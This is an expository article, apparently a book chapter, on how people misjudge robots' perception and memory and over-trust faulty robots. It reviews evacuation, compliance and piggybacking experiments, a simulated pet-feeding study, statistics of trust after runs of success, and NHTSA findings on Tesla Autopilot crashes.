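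People may also assume that a robot knows things its sensors could not detect. Thellman and de Graaf's 2023 workshop paper, *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, describes an online experiment in which a person distracted the robot Pepper and moved a ball from under one cup to another while it looked away. Of the 155 participants, 19% explained what Pepper did next by saying that it knew the person was deceiving it. Robots generally have no such understanding of other minds. The participants who gave this explanation were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a bargaining task, so beliefs about what a robot knows can affect how people treat it.

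### How much of a table a camera covers

Robots miss things more often because their cameras are pointing the wrong way than because something like a curtain blocks the view. The field of view is the angle within which a camera or an eye can see, and Pepper's is 54.4 degrees from side to side. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026) compare this with more than 180 degrees for a person, and mention that Fetch, a one-armed robot, has a similarly narrow 54 degrees.

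An angle is hard to picture, but it converts easily into a width. If the camera looks straight ahead, half of the angle lies on each side, and the width $w$ that it covers at a distance $d$ is

$$w = 2d\tan\left(\frac{54.4^\circ}{2}\right) \approx 1.03\,d.$$

At a distance of 1 metre, Pepper therefore sees a strip about 1.03 metres wide. The tables Wang and colleagues used were 1.82 metres long. With its head still and pointed at the middle, Pepper would see 56% of such a table and miss about 40 centimetres at each end. A person in the same place needs a view of only 85 degrees to see the whole length at once. She may have to turn her eyes to read a label at the far end, but she will notice a cup there.

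Pepper sees less of the table as it moves closer. At half a metre, where a robot can reach the objects, the visible strip is only 51 centimetres wide. To see the full length of the table without moving its head, Pepper would have to stand about 1.8 metres away, too far to pick anything up. Its vertical field of view is even narrower, at 44.6 degrees compared with about 160 for a person. At 1 metre, that covers 82 centimetres of height, about one or two shelves of a bookcase.

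A robot can't look around while its task keeps its head in one place, though it may know what is at both ends of a table if it has just looked around the room. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot sorting things in the middle of a table while a person watches a video at the right-hand end. She wants the cup that she left at the other end and asks, "Can you pass the cup?" The robot has not looked there, so it has to search, and if it looks to the right first, she will wonder what it is doing. If she had known how little it could see, she could have told it where the cup was.

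Conversation can also fix a robot's head in place. Sievers' Pepper took pictures with a camera on its forehead and always tried to keep looking at the person it was talking to. In a kitchen, it recognised the room but could not see what was on the stove next to that person. When someone put a pot in front of it, it identified and mentioned the pot. Looking attentively at its user makes a robot seem observant, but here it kept Pepper from seeing the stove.

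### Marking the edge of the view

Wang and colleagues tested whether people could judge Pepper's field of view, and whether showing them its limits would help. They recruited 41 people at their university, aged 18 to 30, and gave them a model aeroplane to finish. Twelve tools and parts lay on a table in front of Pepper. Each participant needed four of them and had to guess whether the robot could see each one. Participants asked for the items they thought it could see and said they would get the others themselves. Nobody told them whether their guesses were correct.

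Participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer images to the wearer's view of a real room. The headset showed four kinds of marker. Every participant made one guess with no marker, one with deeper eye sockets and one with small blocks beside the eyes. For the last guess, about half saw panels running from the eyes to the table, and the others saw blocks on the table.

| Marker | Correct guesses | Average time | Confidence of those who were wrong (out of 7) |
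|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 41 (66%) | 9.6 seconds | 5.57 |
| Eyes set back in deeper sockets | 35 of 41 (85%) | 11.0 seconds | 5.5 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 29 of 41 (71%) | 9.5 seconds | 5.25 |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 17 of 21 (81%) | 6.6 seconds | 6.5 |
| Blocks on the table | 19 of 20 (95%) | 11.4 seconds | Not given (one person) |

Without a marker, participants were right about 66% of the time, and even that may overstate how well they understood what Pepper could see. Two of the four objects were always in Pepper's view, one was in view half the time and one never was, so someone who simply assumed that Pepper saw the whole table would have been right about 62.5% of the time. Similar scores are what one would expect if people assume the robot shares their own field of view. They aren't proof, because the published scores combine the mistake of asking Pepper for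 an object it can't see with the opposite mistake of fetching an object it could have passed.

Blocks on the table worked best because they mark the boundary where the objects are. With blocks beside the eyes, viewers have to work out where the lines of sight would fall on a table some distance away, and these blocks helped only two more people than no marker. Deeper sockets require the same reasoning, so their 85% result is surprising. Wang and colleagues suggest that people can imagine looking out of sunken eyes because they know what it is like to look out of their own. The socket result is the most useful for household robots because manufacturers can build deeper sockets into the head and no one has to wear a headset.

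These comparisons are less certain than they look from the percentages. Wang and colleagues tested each score against a 50% chance of being right, not against the score without a marker. That standard is too low, because assuming that the robot sees everything gets 62.5%. The panels and the table blocks also always came last, after participants had thought about the question three times. Slightly more than half the participants agreed that they had experience with robots, so complete novices might do worse.

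The only clear difference in times was between the panels and the table blocks. Some people who saw blocks on the table took a while to understand how the blocks related to the robot's eyes. One participant used their own arms as the walls to work out what would be hidden.

Participants answered faster with the panels, but they also made their most confident mistakes with them. The four who guessed wrong rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7. They thought the panels, which marked what was out of the robot's sight, showed what it could see. The headset can only add light to a scene, so the panels were translucent and the tools behind them remained visible. To some participants, the panels looked like beams coming out of Pepper's eyes. One concluded that the robot could see a screwdriver behind a panel because "the flare illuminated the red screwdriver".

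Four people are too few for a reliable average, but people were also confident without a marker. The 14 who guessed wrong in that condition still rated their confidence at 5.57 on average, and the overall average of 5.73 implies about 5.8 for those who guessed right. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a person has judged the robot's view correctly. A marker that people misread, like a clear but false idea from a film, can be worse than none.

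### Seeing, recognising and remembering

An object in a robot's field of view produces only an image on a sensor. To pass someone a cup, the robot must also recognise it as a cup and, if it is no longer in view, remember where it was. A person who watches a friend put her keys in a drawer sees them, knows that they are keys and can still say ten minutes later where they are, but a robot may only see them.

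What a robot recognises can depend on the camera angle. When Sievers placed Pepper near someone working at a computer, the model sometimes identified the laptop and sometimes reported a tablet, because the camera did not always capture the whole scene. The person at the desk could not tell from the robot's behaviour which of the two it had recognised. If she said "close the laptop", the robot might look straight at the laptop without recognising it as one.

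A robot's memory is easier to misjudge, because it may retain what was said but not what it saw. Sievers' Pepper took a picture every four seconds. Whenever a person spoke, the software sent the model the entire conversation but only the latest picture, to save data and money. The robot could therefore repeat what a user had said about her keys fifteen minutes earlier, but without earlier pictures it had no record of where she had put them unless someone had said so aloud. The camera also missed anything that happened entirely between two pictures. A user who notices how well the robot follows the conversation could easily assume that it has followed her movements too.

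Robots that handle objects often have the same limitation. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026), Kadam and Parsa explain that most vision-language-action models, the kind of network that Figure's robots run on, use only the current images. Long histories take a lot of computing, and a model trained on them may pick up misleading patterns. For instance, it might learn to reach for a cup because its arm was already moving that way, even if no one had asked for the cup. A model that uses only current images cannot recover an event that is no longer visible, even when the network it is built on can process video (*ActMem*, 2026). Kadam and Parsa describe one exception, a system that saves selected images and can handle tasks requiring several minutes of recall.

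A movable head and a memory help a robot handle objects outside its view, but not yet reliably. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action*, built a humanoid that scans the scene when it can't find the object it needs, stores where things are and updates this record as it works. They tested it on five tasks, such as putting an object in a basket, in which the object started out of view. With its head fixed, the robot failed as soon as the object or the basket left its view. With scanning and memory, it succeeded 28.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.5% for a robot that scanned but kept no lasting record. So a user who sees a robot look around the room has some reason to think it will find her cup, but much less than if a person had looked.

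These limits also complicate the ball experiments. Participants had to decide whether Pepper would think the ball was in its old basket or its new one, and both answers assume that Pepper remembers the ball. A robot that works only from the current image would have no belief, true or false, about the location of a ball it couldn't see. Even a person who reasoned carefully about what the robot had seen couldn't predict where it would point.

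A failed handover seldom shows the user which ability the robot lacked. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), people watched a Baxter robot fail to hand over a cup that was, unknown to them, slightly too far away. They wanted an explanation whether the robot did nothing, looked at the cup or repeatedly moved its arm towards it, even when it also shook its head. Because the problem was reach, the experiment doesn't show what people believed about the robot's sight. But a robot that hasn't seen the cup, doesn't recognise it or has forgotten it may also do nothing. A user who wrongly concludes that the cup was too far away will move it closer and still believe that the robot can see the whole table.

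Researchers have tested only some of these confusions. Thellman and Ziemke examined whether people think a robot can see through an obstacle, and Wang and colleagues examined whether people know how wide a robot's view is. The experiment with rattling containers did not separate hearing a sound from recognising what it meant. None of these experiments tested whether people who know that a robot has seen something also assume that it recognised the thing and will remember it. In a simple test, researchers could let participants watch a robot look at a mug, then remove the mug and ask them whether the robot saw it, could tell it from a glass, and could say the next day where it had been. Researchers could then put the same questions to the robot.

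## People who follow a robot that is wrong

A mistaken belief about what a robot knows does little harm until someone acts on it. In a study reported in 2016, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology filled a hallway with artificial smoke and had a robot show people the way out. Some of these people had just watched the same robot get lost.

### The fire alarm at Georgia Tech

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech, 2016) describes an experiment in which each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room. Most volunteers were college students, and they did not know the study's real purpose. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. It led some volunteers into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice before it reached the right one.

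The volunteer closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, not to the doorway the volunteer had come in by, which had exit signs.

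Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, report that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide badly minutes before. The researchers had expected those 13 people to ignore it. With a group that small, the result is compatible with a true share of followers as low as 75%, so some people might well refuse in a larger study, but probably not many.

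The choice is also surprising because people leaving a building sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, according to Georgia Tech, and here they did the reverse. But the smoke was in the hallway they had walked along, so some of them might have looked for another way out even without a robot. The experiment compared a good robot guide with a bad one and had no group without a robot, so it can't show how many people the robot diverted.

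The robot was also pointing to a real exit, so if the volunteers made a mistake, it was relying on a robot that had given them little reason to trust it.

The team tested worse failures in exploratory trials with 16 of its 42 participants. For several of them, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. Some still followed it when the alarm went off. In another trial, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way, and most people still did not go back to the entrance they had used. Across all the trials, 40 of the 42 participants (95%) either followed the robot or stayed beside it.

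People who stayed beside the robot are hard to classify, because they may have been waiting for a better instruction. Sixteen people spread over several kinds of failure are also too few to show how common each reaction is. But the trials do suggest a limit to how far people will follow a robot, since Georgia Tech reports that participants questioned its directions when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Earlier errors did not have this effect.

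### The same failure on a screen

The researchers had expected quite a different result because, in virtual evacuations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016), which tested 319 people in a simulated office, describes a single mistake as enough to cause a large loss of trust.

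People at a computer can think calmly about the robot's last mistake, and a wrong choice has no consequences for them. In a smoky hallway, with an alarm ringing and the robot in front of them, people have to decide quickly, and stress may have made them forget the mistake. But the hallway also belongs to a university that is responsible for their safety, so they may instead have assumed that it would not let a robot lead them into danger. The contrast between the two settings fits both explanations equally well.

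### Orange juice on a plant

People also go along with faulty robots when nothing is urgent. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, which looks like an ordinary home. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and his robot received them. The robot worked properly for some visitors, but for others it carried out the wrong command and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

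The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and look up a recipe. Finally, it gave the visitor the password to the friend's account. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40 visitors poured the juice into the plant.

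In the experiment mentioned earlier, a robot's faults lowered its ratings but not people's willingness to do what it asked. The original report, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), adds that their willingness depended on whether they could undo the action, such as putting letters in a bin, or could not, such as pouring juice into a plant pot.

Although compliance was similar for the two versions of the robot, the experiment rules out only a very large drop in compliance with the faulty one, not a moderate drop. If 20 people met each version, 16 could have poured the juice for the working robot and only 11 for the faulty one without the difference being statistically significant.

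### A treasure hunt with iCub

In *Expectations Vs. Reality*, Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues (2021) had 68 Italians play a game in which they could win or lose money. The participants were 38 years old on average, and none worked in robotics. Each person was alone with iCub, a child-like humanoid robot, and had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs and win €7.50. They could touch the robot's chest for a hint, which it gave by pointing or speaking.

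During the game, the robot went wrong in four ways. It wished players good luck in a distorted voice, jerked to a halt while pointing, garbled a spoken hint, and slumped over with a loud electrical noise, as if it had crashed, before restarting. An earlier online test had found these faults to be the most severe of several versions, yet only 22 of the 63 players included in the analysis noticed all four.

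The robot told any player who found all five eggs that there was a sixth. The player could then look for it, doubling the prize if they found it and losing everything if they didn't. All 15 players who got that far chose to look. Questionnaires showed no clear loss of trust compared with 61 people who had played with a fully working robot in an earlier study.

The 15 out of 15 result is weaker evidence of over-trust than it seems. The robot's hints were correct throughout, and the garbled one also appeared on a screen. A bad loudspeaker is little evidence of whether a robot knows where an egg is, so players who kept asking for hints were arguably judging it well. The gamble was also nearly fair. Seven of the 15 found the extra egg, so accepting the offer was worth €7.00 on average (7/15 × €15), compared with €7.50 for refusing. Several players also said that the prize was much less than they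 earned in an hour.

The comparison with the earlier group is also imperfect because the new players were older on average and did worse from the start, before most of the faults had occurred. The new players also went back for further hints less often than the earlier ones. Aroyo and colleagues put this down to who the players were and how much they cared about winning, but they can't rule out the faults as a partial cause.

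### A robot at the dormitory door

The people in *Piggybacking Robots* by Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) did not know they were in an experiment. On evenings in March 2016, the researchers placed a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories. When it was outside, it asked anyone who came by, "Would you let me in?" When it was inside, it asked to be let out. A hidden operator drove it and chose its words from a short list. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week earlier the students had received an email about thieves who had entered by following residents.

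In some trials, the robot carried a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub. The 72 trials involved 108 people, who came alone or in groups of two to five.

| Robot and request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
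| Cookie robot, asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Most people on their own walked past the plain robot. One backed away and used a door 20 metres away, and another ran to fetch the security guard. Many who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for. People on their own were less likely to walk past the robot with cookies, because the cookies gave them an idea of its purpose.

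Booth and colleagues count every case in which someone let the robot in as over-trust, which they define as an unfounded belief that the robot neither deceives anyone nor carries any risk. This definition is broader than trusting a robot to do something it can't. A student who lets the robot in because it is carrying cookies may have no beliefs about its abilities, and one woman admitted that she let it in only to share the video on Snapchat.

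The most quoted result is that people helped the robot in 13 of the 15 trials in which someone mentioned that it might be a bomb, compared with 29 of the other 57. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.078), and the interviews may have produced part of it. Booth and colleagues describe asking people who had helped what concerns they had, but asking those who had refused why they refused. Asking about concerns may lead people to name a danger they had not thought of at the door.

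It is unclear whether people are more careless with robots than with each other. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report on undercover agents who, around 1999, tried to follow airport employees into restricted areas and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts.

### Why people might follow

Alan Wagner, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, suspects that people believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". Most of the evacuation volunteers gave similar reasons afterwards, saying that the robot knew more than they did or that nobody would have programmed it to lead people astray. A visitor to the Robot House said, "I would expect of a robot to always give me the right answer".

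But people often construct reasons after they have acted. The odd requests are also evidence against this explanation, because the faults lowered people's opinion of the robot without a matching fall in compliance. The explanation fits the evacuation better, because a volunteer could reasonably think that a robot that was bad at finding a conference room might still know the fire exits. Lee and See recommend judging functions separately, though the volunteers had no evidence that the robot knew the exits.

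Researchers at Georgia Tech suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Booth and colleagues mention that several volunteers told the researchers the large lit-up sign made the robot seem legitimate. The idea that people treat robots as authorities also has some support outside emergencies. In *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* by Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015), about half of the participants continued a tedious task at a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The robot's body and apparent autonomy made no detectable difference, and the researchers suspect that its perceived authority mattered more.

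Authority does not explain what people did in the dormitory, where the robot had none and said "Please!" to people who ignored it. Accounts of the Robot House differ on whether authority influenced people there. Washburn and colleagues write that nobody cited the robot's authority as a reason. Salem and colleagues recall that a few participants mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people followed an authority's orders, which suggests that they had authority in mind.

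Stress can't be necessary for compliance, since the Robot House visitors were calmly preparing lunch, but it may still make people notice less. Washburn and colleagues tested attention directly in a university library, where participants followed a delivery robot with packages. At one stop, only half noticed an emergency exit just outside their field of view, and none did when the robot was more engaging. If people can miss a door during a fairly dull delivery, they could certainly miss one while a smoke alarm sounds and a robot waves lit-up arms. Washburn and colleagues report that only a third of the evacuation volunteers noticed the doorway they had come in by, so the other two-thirds were hardly choosing between two routes when they followed the robot. The treasure hunters who missed a staged crash were presumably absorbed in their game in the same way.

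The dormitory residents could obviously just walk on, and most people who were alone did. Politeness may explain why others stopped. Booth and colleagues suggest that people who treat a robot as a social being find it rude to shut a door on it. They also think that people in groups felt reassured by each other's presence. Politeness could explain the orange juice as well, since guests don't like to argue with the household, but it doesn't explain why people would run into an unknown corridor during a fire.

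Washburn and colleagues also suggest that people who have agreed to join a study find it easier to agree to further requests. Their own results show that agreeing to take part isn't enough to make people comply. At the end of one route, the robot stopped in front of an emergency exit and beeped. Everyone waited for a full minute without opening the door. Washburn and colleagues treat this as a case where people did not over-trust a robot. However, the participants said they were unsure what the robot wanted, so they may have been confused rather than cautious. When the robot bumped against the door, all three people who saw it thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it.

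The evacuation is therefore best explained by a combination of three factors: people saw one obvious route, a machine labelled as an expert was pointing to it, and they had no time to look for another. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time. Wagner's current project, described in Penn State's *CAREER*, runs until May 2027 and still aims to identify the causes, including the effects of an ambiguous situation and of recent experience with the robot.

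### Trust in the robot or trust in the university

All of these explanations assume that people were responding to the robot, but they may also have been relying on the university. A volunteer in a university building knows that the institution approved the study and that its staff are nearby. She may think that the smoke is probably part of the experiment, or a drill, and that no university would let a machine lead her into a real fire. Wagner and his co-authors define over-trust as misunderstanding a risk, and she would have judged this one correctly, because the true risk in the smoky hallway was close to nil. Suppose she thinks there is a one in 100 chance that the fire is real and expects the robot to be wrong half the time. She would then put her chance of following it into danger at one in 200, so it could be sensible for her to follow the robot even if she thinks poorly of it.

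The participant may also follow the robot because she wants to help the researchers. They put a robot with lit-up arms in the hallway, so she may assume they want her to do what it indicates. Such cues about what researchers want are called demand characteristics, and a participant who responds to them would look the same on video as one who trusts the robot.

Salem and colleagues found direct evidence of this in their own experiment. When they asked participants in writing to explain what they had done, eight of the 40 referred to the experiment or said that they would not normally behave like that. One wrote, "I did it because I was taking part in an experiment". The true number may be higher, because nobody asked about it directly. Another 26 answers described following instructions without question, which the researchers call "autopilot mode". This could reflect over-trust in the robot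 or obedience to the experimenter, since some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher.

Salem and colleagues also explain why the problem is hard to remove. Trust requires a person to have something to lose, and an ethics board is unlikely to approve a study that puts participants at real risk. Even if the danger were real, participants would probably feel safe because they know a university is running the study.

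Researchers have responded in several ways, most simply by hiding the test. The Georgia Tech team did this by presenting the walk and the survey as the whole study. Wagner's group, now at Penn State, has since repeated this with more people. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, and the robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. They report that 95.28% followed. No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the calculation probably leaves out six participants.

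This confirms that people will follow a robot away from the exit they know. It does not clearly confirm the more worrying part of the 2016 result, because the study mainly compared individuals with groups and one design of robot guide with another, not robots that had failed with robots that hadn't. Although the alarm surprised the participants, they still knew they were in a university's robot experiment.

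People in the virtual evacuations also knew they were in a study and could guess what the researchers wanted, yet they abandoned the faulty robot. A wish to please therefore cannot by itself explain why people followed the robot in the physical experiment. The simulations don't answer the other half of the objection, because no university safety office is responsible for a simulated building.

The dormitory study deals best with demand characteristics because its participants did not know anyone was watching. It also gives the lowest figure, 19% for people alone with the plain robot. Even there, the institution may have influenced their behavior. Booth and colleagues suggest that residents who suspected a bomb left the matter to the guard or the staff responsible for looking after them.

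Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) acknowledge in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that some of their experiments conflict with their own risk-based account of trust. A useful next experiment would keep the smoke but replace the robot with a lit cardboard arrow for half the volunteers. If as many people follow the arrow as the robot, the result reflects how people respond to official-looking directions in a university building and has little to do with robots. The arrow could also give bad directions on the way in, to test whether people forgive a sign's mistakes as readily as a robot's.

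### Outside the laboratory

Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns against assuming that people will behave in a real emergency as they do in a laboratory, and calls for experiments with real robots under realistic conditions. He knew of only one such evacuation test with a physical robot outside his own group's work, in which about 12% of the evacuees followed the robot. The gap between 12% and 100% is too wide to be chance and probably reflects differences in set-up, such as whether people faced the robot alone or in a crowd that was already moving.

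Even if the volunteers at Georgia Tech trusted the university and not the robot, the same habit could lead people to over-rely on any robot with a respectable name on it. A patient may follow a hospital's robot because she trusts the hospital, and the owner of a home robot may assume that no company would sell a dangerous one. Trust in the institution is justified in an experiment because researchers have made sure that nobody gets hurt, but a robot on sale has no experimenter nearby to keep its user safe. The habit would protect people better from an unmarked robot on the pavement, as the dormitory results suggest.

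Most such errors would be small and happen at home. Salem and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning robot that reminds a person with dementia to take the same dose several times. That person isn't rushed by smoke or trying to please a researcher, but may also have no good way to check whether the robot is right.

The robots in these studies communicated little. The evacuation robot pointed, and the dormitory robot had a few stock phrases. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* by Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), people in a simulated building were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd if it explained its directions. A robot with a language model can explain any route, including a wrong one. Participants in these experiments couldn't ask the robot why it was pointing at a dark room, and a fluent answer might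 have persuaded some of those who hesitated.

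## How trust grows when a robot works most of the time

The volunteers in the smoky hallway had known their robot for a few minutes, and half of them had seen it fail. A robot's owner, by contrast, has usually seen it work nearly every day and has to decide whether it is still worth checking. In the pet-feeding experiment mentioned earlier, Ullrich and colleagues used a series of short videos to present four weeks of such decisions.

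### Four weeks with a feeding robot

The 110 participants were mostly students, 26 years old on average. They imagined going on a 28-day safari and leaving a beloved cat at home with a robot that fed it. Every day they chose between two outings. If they went into the jungle, they saw pictures and learned interesting facts. If they drove to another village, they sat through a dull video of the trip but found out whether the robot had fed the cat. If it hadn't, they could call relatives to feed it. The cat could live for two and a half days without food.

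Before the trip, participants watched a clip of the robot preparing food and read several customer reviews. The study randomly varied whether the clip showed a success or a failure and whether the reviews were enthusiastic or disappointed. The robot then worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth week, it failed three days in a row, and the cat died if its owner was in the jungle for all three days.

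| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Trust rose by 2.8 points in three weeks, and 2.2 of those points came in the first week. Checking fell by a little over a quarter between the first week and the third. Of the 110 cats, 64 (58%) died. Participants who had a pet in real life lost fewer cats than the others (51% against 63%), but the difference could be due to chance.

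Participants averaged 2.3 checks a week, which could have saved nearly all the cats if the checks had been evenly spaced. If a check on any of the three bad days was enough, someone who drove to the village every third day (2.33 checks a week) would never have lost her cat. If everyone had checked at the average rate but on random days, about 30% of the cats would have died ((1 − 2.3/7)³), but nearly twice that share did. Some participants probably kept checking often while others had almost stopped, so the average describes neither group well. Checking may also have fallen further just before the robot failed.

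### What the clip and the reviews changed

The clip had a large effect on trust at first. Before the trip, people who had seen the robot succeed rated their trust in it at 6.5, and people who had seen it fail rated theirs at 3.5. The gap shrank to 0.8 points after one week of use (7.6 against 6.8) and was 0.9 after three weeks. The reviews had a smaller effect, with a difference of 0.6 points before the trip and no significant difference during the three good weeks. Neither the clip nor the reviews significantly affected how often people checked or how many cats died.

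Ullrich and colleagues conclude that people largely neglected both the reviews and the clip. That seems right for the trust ratings, and it suggests that the company videos described earlier may shape a buyer's opinion mainly until she has used the robot for a week or so. The conclusion is too strong for behaviour. Among people who had seen the robot succeed, 64% lost the cat, compared with 52% of those who had seen it fail. With about 55 people in each group, the true rate among those who saw it succeed could be anywhere from 6 points lower to 30 points higher, so a warning that saved one cat in eight could easily have gone undetected. The effect of the reviews on checking also narrowly missed significance (p ≈ 0.053).

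After the robot failed, people who had read enthusiastic reviews trusted it less than people who had read disappointed ones (2.98 versus 3.87). The praise seems to have made the failure more of a let-down.

People may have stopped checking because the jungle was more fun than the car, and after three good weeks they had an excuse to choose it. They may also have adjusted their beliefs to suit their choice, because it is uncomfortable to enjoy a safari while thinking that the cat may be starving. Ullrich and colleagues add that people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and people must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people turn over A and 4, and only about 4% correctly choose A and 7. The 7 matters because a vowel behind it would break the rule, while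 nothing behind the 4 could. An owner makes a similar mistake if she judges a robot by the chores it already does well and never tries it on one it might fail.

No real cat was at risk in the experiment. Participants said they behaved much as they would in reality (an average of 2.0, where 1 meant "just the same" and 7 "completely different"), but people may not know how they would treat a real pet. They would probably check on it more, but a real check would take up a day of their holiday rather than just require watching a boring video, so people could check either more or less than they did in the experiment. Participants rated the robot as only moderately realistic.

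Ullrich and colleagues also consider the objection that the test was unfair because anyone would trust a machine that had worked so many times. They answer that people in real life do come to harm after long runs of luck, such as skiers who have crossed an avalanche slope safely for years. That is true, but whether the participants were wrong to trust the robot depends on how much they could infer from three good weeks.

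### What 21 flawless days prove

Suppose the robot has the same chance $f$ of failing each day, and what happens on one day doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting through 21 days without a failure is then $(1-f)^{21}$. To find out how unreliable the robot could be without its record being very surprising, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-f)^{21} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.13.$$

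A robot that fails on 13% of days, almost once a week, will still work perfectly for its first three weeks in one case out of 20. So 21 flawless days can't rule out a 13% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

That is the pessimistic end of the range. For a best guess, one can start by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance of another success after $n$ in a row is then $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. After 21 successful days, this gives 22/23, or about 96%.

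A 96% chance for tomorrow sounds reassuring, but the owner is away for another week. On the same assumptions, the chance of seven more good days is

$$\frac{22}{23}\times\frac{23}{24}\times\cdots\times\frac{28}{29} = \frac{22}{29} \approx 76\%.$$

A participant who stopped checking after three perfect weeks, with no other information, accepted a 24% chance of at least one missed meal in the fourth week.

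| Flawless days | Highest daily failure rate still compatible (95% level) | Best guess for the next day, starting from no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 89% |
| 21 | 13% | 96% |
| 59 | 5% | 98% |
| 365 | 0.8% | 99.7% |

In the worked example at the beginning, leaving a robot unchecked made sense only if it succeeded more than 95% of the time. It takes 59 days without a failure to be confident of that, but most of the increase in participants' trust came in the first seven days.

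The participants had less evidence than 21 days of results. They saw the result of a feeding only when they drove to the village, which the average person did about eight times in the first three weeks. Unless a check also revealed what had happened on the days before, that person had seen eight successes, which are compatible with a failure rate of 31%. Participants learned nothing about the robot on the days they went on safari, though those felt like good days too.

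The cat would survive one missed meal. If failures on different days were independent, a robot with a failure rate of one in 23 would have about a one in 12,000 chance of failing on three given days in a row. But a jammed feeder stays jammed until somebody clears it. For a fault like that, the same calculations apply to the daily chance that it starts.

Assuming that a buyer starts with no opinion is also rather strict. She may know that feeders of this kind rarely break, in which case she can reasonably trust hers sooner. Her best source would be other owners. If 100 of them had each had three weeks without a failure, that would be 2,100 days, and the highest failure rate compatible with that record would fall to 0.14%. Reviews are a biased sample, since people write them when they are delighted or furious. Still, the participants gave most weight to their own experience, the smallest body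 of evidence they could have used.

All of these figures assume that conditions stay the same. Ullrich and colleagues argue that trust usually becomes misplaced when conditions change. Engineers design and test a machine for typical conditions, and most days are typical, so the machine nearly always works. Each success adds to the owner's trust until she uses the machine in harder conditions, where it is more likely to fail. Their example is a driver who switches on an autopilot on a winding mountain road. Even a long record of success on the motorway is little evidence that the autopilot will work there. Similarly, 365 perfect days in one kitchen don't justify giving a robot a 99.7% chance of working in the kitchen of a new flat.

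### Cars that need watching

The best evidence of how trust grows outside the laboratory comes from cars with driver assistance, because millions of people use them and a regulator collects reports of their crashes. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle in front. It is a Level 2 system, which means the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over.

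The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside about half of them, for instance because there was too little data or another driver was at fault. Of the remaining 467 crashes, 13 were fatal, killing 14 people. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do. The summary attributes this gap to Autopilot's design, which took over a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on but did too little to keep the driver's attention on the road.

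In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the timing for 109 of these. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten. A car at 100 km/h covers almost 140 metres in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. These drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for showing that they were paying attention.

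Another 145 crashes happened when cars lost traction on slippery roads, where Tesla advised against using Autopilot. Trips in good conditions can't show a driver how the system will perform on such roads. But the data don't show how long the drivers in these crashes had used Autopilot or whether they knew of Tesla's advice.

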